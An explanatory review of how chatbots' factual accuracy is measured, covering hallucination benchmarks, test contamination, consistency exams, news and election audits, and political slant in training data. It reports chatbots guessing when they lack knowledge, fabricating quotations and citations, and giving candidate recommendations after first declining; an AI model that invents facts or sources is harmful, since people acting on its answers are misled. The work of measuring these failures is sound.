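People ask chatbots about too many subjects to test each with a few thousand questions, so testers usually sample broad fields such as law or health. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

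### Short factual questions in six fields

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They had a program based on GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources and discard any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. One legal question, for example, is which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case (Faulkner County).

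Models have to answer without search, and the testers tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or an abstention. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The answer "25" is partly correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply like "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention.

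If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and withheld answers, then:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A right answer adds a point, a wrong one takes a point away, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. Kalai and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of scoring.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 answers about 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and the other 9 answers are partly correct or withheld. Only 12% of all its answers are false, but its hallucination rate is 57% (12/21) because that rate counts only the questions it doesn't answer fully correctly.

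The hallucination rate can rise without any new errors. If Fable 5.2 answered those 9 remaining questions correctly, it would have 88 right and 12 wrong, and its hallucination rate would be 100%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it can't get more than about 4 questions in 100 wrong, whatever its accuracy. But it also answers fewer questions, possibly because it has less knowledge. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different reasoning settings, and the lowest of them is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so it can't answer more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

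Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60 questions in 100 right and 2 wrong, against Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong. If each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, Fable 5.2 leads by 67 to 58. If each error loses three points, it trails by 43 to 54. This comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which might withhold more answers if the testers announced the heavier penalty. Someone who wants ideas to check might prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who will act on the answer without checking might be better off with Gemini.

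A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third with a rate of 8%.

### A year of improvement

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score (the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong) above zero. A program that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, getting 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got slightly more right, 39%, but it guessed on most of the rest and got about 49% wrong, for a net score of around −10.

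Progress since then has been very fast. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. In October 2026, the company made the test harder. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to separate the models, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models do worse on the new one, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

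The change in guessing is even more striking for Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor's rate is 4%. Google may have achieved this in several ways, but such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that models of this type will inevitably guess when they lack the answer.

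### Which models led in which fields

No model was the best in every subject in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models were uneven too, with Grok 4 Fast ranking sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

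Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model for the subject they need. This advice is sensible for a law firm but less useful to someone who pays for one chatbot and asks it about everything. Their conclusion also counts against the strong version of the case for a single assistant, which holds that one model would be best for every subject.

A model can lead in net score by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis attributes Anthropic's high position mainly to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's mainly to accuracy. Claude's first place in law therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it answered the most law questions correctly.

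These results don't show which subjects models know best. The company's chart of the fields colours each model's score by how it compares with the best and worst scores in that field. The chart therefore shows which model leads in law, but not whether models in general do better in law than in health. Even the raw scores wouldn't settle this, because the program that wrote the questions selected them partly by how badly leading models did on them. If it happened to keep harder questions in health than in law, models would look weaker in health.

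### Long answers in law, medicine, research and programming

Most people ask a chatbot for an explanation and then ask about something in it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of this type, using 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another model wrote the user's follow-up question, so every conversation had three answers.

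In law, medicine and research, the model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A checking program picked out individual claims, searched the web, and read the cited documents in full where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test, but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions are supposed to have answers that don't change. Checking only that the paper exists would have missed this error.

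Programming worked differently. The checker looked for invented software packages, functions and options, and a whole answer failed if it contained one.

To save money, the team used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, and all 200 in programming. The strongest setup was Claude Opus 4.5 with search, which had an average rate of 30%. Without search, its rate was 60%. The averages hide large differences between the fields:

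| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Without search, both models did much worse in medicine than in law, but with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly better in medicine. The ranking of subjects depends on whether the model can look things up, and probably on how the team chose its questions. The medical questions came from particular clinical guidelines, and half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations. Many of the legal questions were the kind found on bar exams, such as whether a court can hear a witness repeat what the accused said the night before. Thousands of textbooks cover rules like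 that, so models may have had less to gain from looking them up.

The programming figures aren't comparable with the others because they count answers rather than claims. Programming mistakes are also easier to notice. A program that calls a nonexistent function will normally crash when someone runs it, but an invented detail in a summary of a medical guideline causes no such failure.

With search, the models gave far fewer wrong references. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

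Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer came up again later in the conversation. The error rate rose with each answer in the fields that required citations but fell in programming, perhaps because users' programming questions tend to narrow from "build this" to "fix this function".

These rates count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. That standard makes sense for a lawyer who has to file the citation, but it is harsh if the user only wants to know the rule. The checker also makes mistakes. When two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims by hand, it agreed with them on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the judgments about content. The models tested date from late 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 is far more accurate than the models of that time on AA-Omniscience, so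 the best current chatbots would very likely have lower rates here too.

For readers interested in lawyers and patients, the bigger limitation is that none took part. A model wrote the follow-up questions, and it presumably never left out a symptom or misread the answer. The trial of doctors using GPT-4 showed that a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it helps people.

Some tests now come closer to professional work. One, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A document gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is much closer to how a court would treat an invented precedent than a score averaged over claims would be.

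### Whether models had already seen the questions

High scores mean less if the questions and answers were in the training data. This contamination is worst for old tests that anyone can download. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for it in MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found 13.8% of them online in similar wording, together with the right answer, including six of the nine philosophy questions.

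GPT-4o then reworded 100 questions from six subjects, and six models answered the old and new versions. The most demanding rewording replaced names with descriptions, so a question about Abraham Lincoln might refer instead to the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science and 8.3 in biology, but only 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

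Reddy M and Karmakar take this as evidence that the models had partly memorised the questions, especially in law and ethics. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they had about 17 questions per subject, so a fall of 20 points amounts to three or four questions for each model. Replacing a name with a description also adds a step of reasoning, and people would probably do worse on such questions too. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% when the questions were merely paraphrased. The study's averages are also inconsistent, since accuracy falls by 7.0 points when averaged over models and by 11.5 when averaged over subjects.

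Contamination is also only weakly related to the effect of rewording. Science and technical subjects had the largest share of questions online, yet mathematics was one of the subjects that rewording hardly affected.

In a third experiment, the researchers blanked out a word in each question and asked the models to restore it. Five of the six models restored the word in at least half of the questions. The researchers compare this with a chance of about 0.002% of picking the right word at random, but that is the wrong comparison because language models are built to predict words. More suspiciously, the models reproduced a hidden *wrong* answer option word for word in 14.2% of cases on average, although some wrong options are easy to guess.

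The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old, and the exact drops probably don't apply to current ones. The general worry still does, and newer tests are designed to address it. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, the average difference between models' scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. If models start to score higher on the public questions, that will be a sign that those questions have ended up in training data.

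### Consistency on simple tasks

A single score for a subject also doesn't show whether a model gets the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this for 18 models, using questions that don't require specialist knowledge. The tasks include counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, sorting a list, following an odd formatting rule and noticing that an event never happened.

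The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three close variants, for instance with different names or a different layout. The Google researchers kept an original question only if at least three out of four people had solved it and at least one of several leading models had got it wrong at least once. They then asked each model every question six times.

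The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. Suppose a model tries each question six times and makes only one mistake. It has answered correctly 23 times out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to draw four of the six tries at the question it once got wrong, and only 5 of them leave out the mistake, so the group scores 5/15, or 33%.

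The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience but came ninth here, with 93.4% and 73.7%, and refusals explain only a small part of that. A model can evidently outscore its rivals on knowledge and still be less dependable on easy tasks.

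If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual rate is much higher because it tends to fail the same few questions on every try. This makes its answers more consistent, but asking again, as in the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, won't expose those mistakes.

About 73% of all the wrong answers came from misreading images, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. These errors matter in any subject where people upload charts, scans or photographs. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure for questions without images, and between 64% and 89% for questions with images. More reasoning greatly improved results on text but barely improved them on images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its strict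 score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and by 3.1 points on visual ones.

In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the question as written. The models that gave the old Vietnamese province for an address made a similar mistake.

Of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 39% expressed doubt or offered an alternative, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often correct answers also included hedges, so these figures don't establish that doubt in Claude's answers is a useful sign of error.

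Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. They answered each question only once and were not given the variants, so there is no human score on the strict measure, and the exam does not show that people are more reliable than chatbots at these tasks. People were most accurate on images, where models were weakest, and least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following tasks that models nearly always get right. A person checking a chatbot's work is therefore more useful for some kinds of error than for others.

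### Subjects that the tests mostly leave out

Artificial Analysis chose its fields for their economic importance, and they account for 44% of American wages. But wages are a poor guide to what people ask about. Religion, the arts and local affairs have no field of their own. The humanities questions may cover some of these subjects, but their results are combined with those for the social sciences in one score. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

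Fan and colleagues ran a small extra test that gives some idea of how models perform outside the usual fields, with 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science. In the arts, they asked about 50 real works by little-known artists in local galleries and 50 invented works. They did the same with obscure and invented research papers. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented works and papers, but were more likely to make up answers about the real, obscure ones. The subject seemed to make little difference. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model's training data contains just enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one.

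The result is tentative because each group had only 50 questions. If it holds more widely, a question about a village church's marriage rules or a town council's parking policy is risky for the same reason as one about an obscure painting. The model's training data will cover many other churches and councils, but perhaps include only a line or two about the one in question.

Contested questions are also missing, because Jackson and colleagues require every question to have a single correct answer. The launch version of AA-Omniscience included taxation among its subtopics, so it could test whether a model knows the rate that a tax cut introduced. But the rule excludes questions about whether the cut was good for the economy, or how much growth it caused if economists have published several different estimates.

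## Whether searching the web makes answers on news and public matters dependable

Artificial Analysis bars models from searching during its test. That suits a question about a 1963 court case, but people who ask about a war or an election usually want to know the current situation, which no training data can cover. A chatbot has to search to find out, for example, whether the government reversed part of a tax cut in Tuesday's budget.

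Search can fail at several points. The model may not search, or the search engine may rank unsuitable or outdated pages highly. Even when the pages are good, the model may misread them or omit an important condition, and the flawed answer may look as polished as a correct one.

Many examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers.

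### Which pages the answer comes from

When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one of them that it was Francis, who had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Gemini cited no sources and suggested looking for articles on the Dutch broadcaster's website, so it may not have searched the web. Across the whole study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page.

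Chatbots seem to be less dependable when they don't search the web. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots on American voting rules. The researchers judged 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones accurate and complete. Among answers with no citation, where the model had probably not searched, the share was about a third. The gap is large, but this isn't a controlled comparison, because models may skip the search on particular kinds of question.

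When a chatbot searches the web, it may rely on an unsuitable page. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated a lewd joke from a Radio France comedy segment as if it were news. Asked how long Vladimir Putin has been president, it cited two Kremlin pages and the Russian embassy in Ireland. Its answer left out the two constitutional changes that extended his time in office, and an answer can have such an omission even if every sentence in it is true.

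State propaganda outlets increasingly imitate real news organisations, according to Lawfare, so a model can't judge a page's reliability by its appearance. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes. Propaganda campaigns also write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

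Propagandists succeed most easily where nobody else has written about a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

Still, the share of a chatbot's citations that go to official sites is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate chatbots in the voting study, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Gemini also cited about three times as many pages. Across all six chatbots, 60% of citations went to government sites and another 25% to civic nonprofits, so most of the errors in that study probably didn't come from disreputable sources.

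### Old pages and recent changes

Many errors came from good sources that were out of date. When the BBC asked about bird flu in 2025, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006.

For elections from 2024 to 2026, Arizona voters have five calendar days after election day to confirm a signature that officials couldn't match. State law used to allow five business days when a federal office was on the ballot. For the November 3, 2026 election, the change moved the deadline from Tuesday, November 10 to Sunday, November 8. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline at least once. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope is wrong or missing. All six chatbots got this wrong in English, Spanish or both.

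Phan and Nguyen found that models answering from memory named old Vietnamese provinces. Search should prevent that sort of error, but the web has the same imbalance as the training data. After a rule changes, years of guidance and news reports still describe the old one, and perhaps a handful of pages describe the new one. No chatbot did well on Arizona, and De la Fuente and colleagues suspect the reason is a shortage of current, easily found pages.

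Chatbots also make errors about breaking news, for a related reason. Nearly half of their answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, not counting faults in sourcing. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that chatbots combined information from articles published on different days. Some also repeated an early American estimate of more than 10,000 deaths without explaining that it came from a forecasting model, which gave a 35% chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

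### Misread pages and missing conditions

A current, reliable page doesn't help if the model misreads it. Gemini wrote that Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, they were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. In the EBU study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity apparently made up two quotations and reworded a third.

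Perplexity also found nothing about Musk's salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website, and concluded that *according to the broadcaster*, Musk had not made one.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. NPR reports that the cited pages failed to support about one claim in nine. Most of these claims merely lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. Fan and colleagues found much higher rates in long, specialised answers, even with search.

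Missing conditions are harder to spot. ChatGPT told VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. A reader of ChatGPT's answer would think the share was about one in nine.

A chatbot may leave out a condition unless the user already knows to ask about it. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of identification, but officials can still count a ballot without them if they can verify the signature. When the testers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained what happens without them.

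*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes the same weakness in Britain, where rules often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several chatbots gave the rules for one of these as if they applied to all four. Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers to many questions were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The failures were mostly outdated facts, missing caveats and unclear sourcing, and a few answers changed from one day to the next.

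### How often the auditors found errors

The broadcasters' journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

Gemini raised the average a good deal, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three chatbots. The test may have caused part of the difference. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often named the broadcaster as its source while linking to other sites or to none. The EBU thinks the request may have prompted this, and few ordinary users would include one. The four chatbots were almost level on accuracy alone, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

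The graders also had a stake in the results. The broadcasters want chatbots to link to their work more prominently, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI over copyright. That's a reason for some caution about the graders' judgments of tone and context, but hardly about simple facts such as who was Pope.

In a smaller comparison using only the BBC's answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The first round mostly used paid or business versions and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. ChatGPT's accuracy didn't improve, but it ran on GPT-4o both times.

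The American midterms of November 2026 prompted several more audits. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

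The voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues is much easier to interpret, because they published their questions and grading rules. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five that assumed something false or misleading. They put every question to six chatbots in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they used official sources to write out what a complete answer had to contain, and seven analysts then graded the replies.

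Of the ordinary answers in English, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The Spanish answers mostly had the right core information but omitted details a voter would need.

In October, researchers at Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. On the practicalities of voting, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead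 a voter, such as one about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have been wrong or outdated about 7% of the time on average.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, a connection for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. The objection applies more strongly to the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, who used an API for five of their six chatbots and acknowledge that the public versions may behave differently.

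### Chatbots compared with search engines

None of these audits shows whether people would have done better without a chatbot. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in an experiment. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* begins with a survey of 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to find information relevant to their vote.

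The researchers then recruited 2,858 people for a series of randomised trials. Participants rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

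This is the best evidence that chatbots' errors don't generally leave people misinformed, and it is compatible with the audits' high error rates. Someone who reads twenty true statements about vaccines and one false one will probably know more than before. But the trials covered large, long-running subjects with plenty of reliable material. They don't show what happens when a person needs a single fact, such as a registration deadline, and the chatbot gets it wrong. The AISI researchers also note that they tested only a few models, in one country and in short sessions.

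In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 harder questions. The questions covered 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

A chatbot's answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, said a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

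NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the story. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so a single sound link was enough to pass. Chatbots failed less often even by this lenient standard, and their real advantage may be greater, because a person using a search engine still has to pick out the sound link.

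The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. People may see these summaries without choosing to use AI, and Google's users can't switch them off. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent it.

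De la Fuente and colleagues got an even better result when they asked misleading questions. The chatbots refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in only 1% and 2%. So the same chatbots rebutted stories about election fraud more reliably than they explained how to vote by mail. One likely reason is that journalists and fact-checkers had already written the rebuttals. The chatbots hedged more on vaguer claims with less coverage. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

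Publishing a fact check doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating misinformation. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after its fact checks came out.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The published figures range from about 6% to 90%. The table sets out what each one counts.

| Test | Subject | What counted as a failure | Rate |
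|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | General news | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU | General news | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Elections | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Elections | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
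| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules, in English | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group, in Bot Mutiny | Voting practicalities | Outdated or wrong | 13.9% |
| Dewey Square Group, in Bot Mutiny | Voting practicalities | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| NPR | State propaganda | No clear debunking | About 25% |

Much of the spread in the rates comes from differences in what the studies count. In every audit with two rows, the narrower definition cuts the rate by more than half for the same answers. When only outdated and wrong answers are counted, the two studies of practical voting information have similar rates, 12% and 13.9%, even though different teams asked different questions months apart.

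The reported error rate also depends on whether testers grade whole answers or single claims. The same system could have one unsupported claim in nine and a problem in 45% of its answers. If each summary makes five claims, and each claim has an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about 45% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim.

Measured error rates also depend on the choice of questions. In the EBU study, excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent changes to the law, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn against reading their figures as a national average. Some tests are also far from ordinary use, such as one published by the Columbia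 Journalism Review in which researchers asked eight AI search tools to find and cite news articles. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT's search tool was completely right on 28% of the 200 queries and completely wrong on 57%. This is a very poor result for finding and citing articles, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT gets the news itself wrong.

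Hard questions can still be the right ones to ask, since a voter in a state with a new law especially needs to look up the rules. But the results don't give the error rate for a typical question.

Products also differ, and they change quickly. The broadcasters tested free chatbots from the middle of 2025, some running on models that are now old. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds of testing, in the fall of 2025 and the following winter. The answers were better in the second round but still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. CyberScoop reports that between the rounds, Google's AI began answering election queries in private browsing mode with only links, so the researchers were no longer testing quite the same product.

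Even an unchanged product can give a different answer the next day. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once, so small gaps between the chatbots they tested may be due to chance. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions about British government information. It found high variance, with "long tails" that undermine trust, so a model with a good average can still answer some questions badly.

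Finally, a chatbot's error rate can rise while it becomes more useful. By NewsGuard's count, leading chatbots returned a false claim in response to 18% of news prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, as chatbots began to search the web, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all their other answers were sound, the share of prompts that got a sound answer rose from 51% to 65%. Search had replaced refusals with a mix of right and wrong answers. According to Axios, NewsGuard objects that dropping the old caution "has had a real cost", particularly during breaking news. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer, as it does for models without search.

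### Official data and advice on whom to vote for

Developers can avoid some of these errors by choosing sources themselves instead of relying on a general search. According to the newsletter anchorchange, OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to take information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Election officials can help by removing old pages. Caulfield suggests that users ask a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which he finds usually improves the answer. This probably won't help much when most of the pages the chatbot finds give last year's rule.

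A feed of official data works for deadlines because some authority sets them, but people also ask chatbots whom to vote for. NPR put that question to five chatbots while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, including the excuse that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative each a list of candidates to consider. OpenAI replied that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said its two lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a week of September 2026.

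The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such request from a real voter. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced. Even if the voter guides were entirely accurate, Claude's advice depended on a forecast of how others would vote, and a vote for Raman might have served Taylor's purpose just as well.

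## Whether political slant comes from the data or from the developers

A chatbot can work from accurate voter guides and still lean towards one side. If its answer about the tax cut dwells on the deficit and barely mentions jobs, that lean may come from the text it learned from in pretraining, and the developer may not know about it. It may also come from the developer's choices in post-training or in the system prompt. A developer can rewrite a slanted instruction in the system prompt in an afternoon, but pretraining a new model on different text takes far more time and computing power.

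Data and developers overlap as causes of political slant. Developers decide which web pages to keep in the training data, and post-training also uses example replies and ratings, which are data. The important distinction is between a slant that comes from what people in general have written and one that comes from what a company chose to teach its model.

### Left and right in open training data

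Ceron and colleagues measured the political balance of the data behind the open model families Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They chose these families because their training data barely overlap, so a political lean in all three couldn't come from one shared collection. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, nearly all by random sampling.

Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of them breaking ties. "Neutral" covers recipes as well as political texts with no evident side. The team tested the labels on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated. The two models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which they often took for neutral. The true imbalance may therefore be larger than the measured one:

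| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example replies | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
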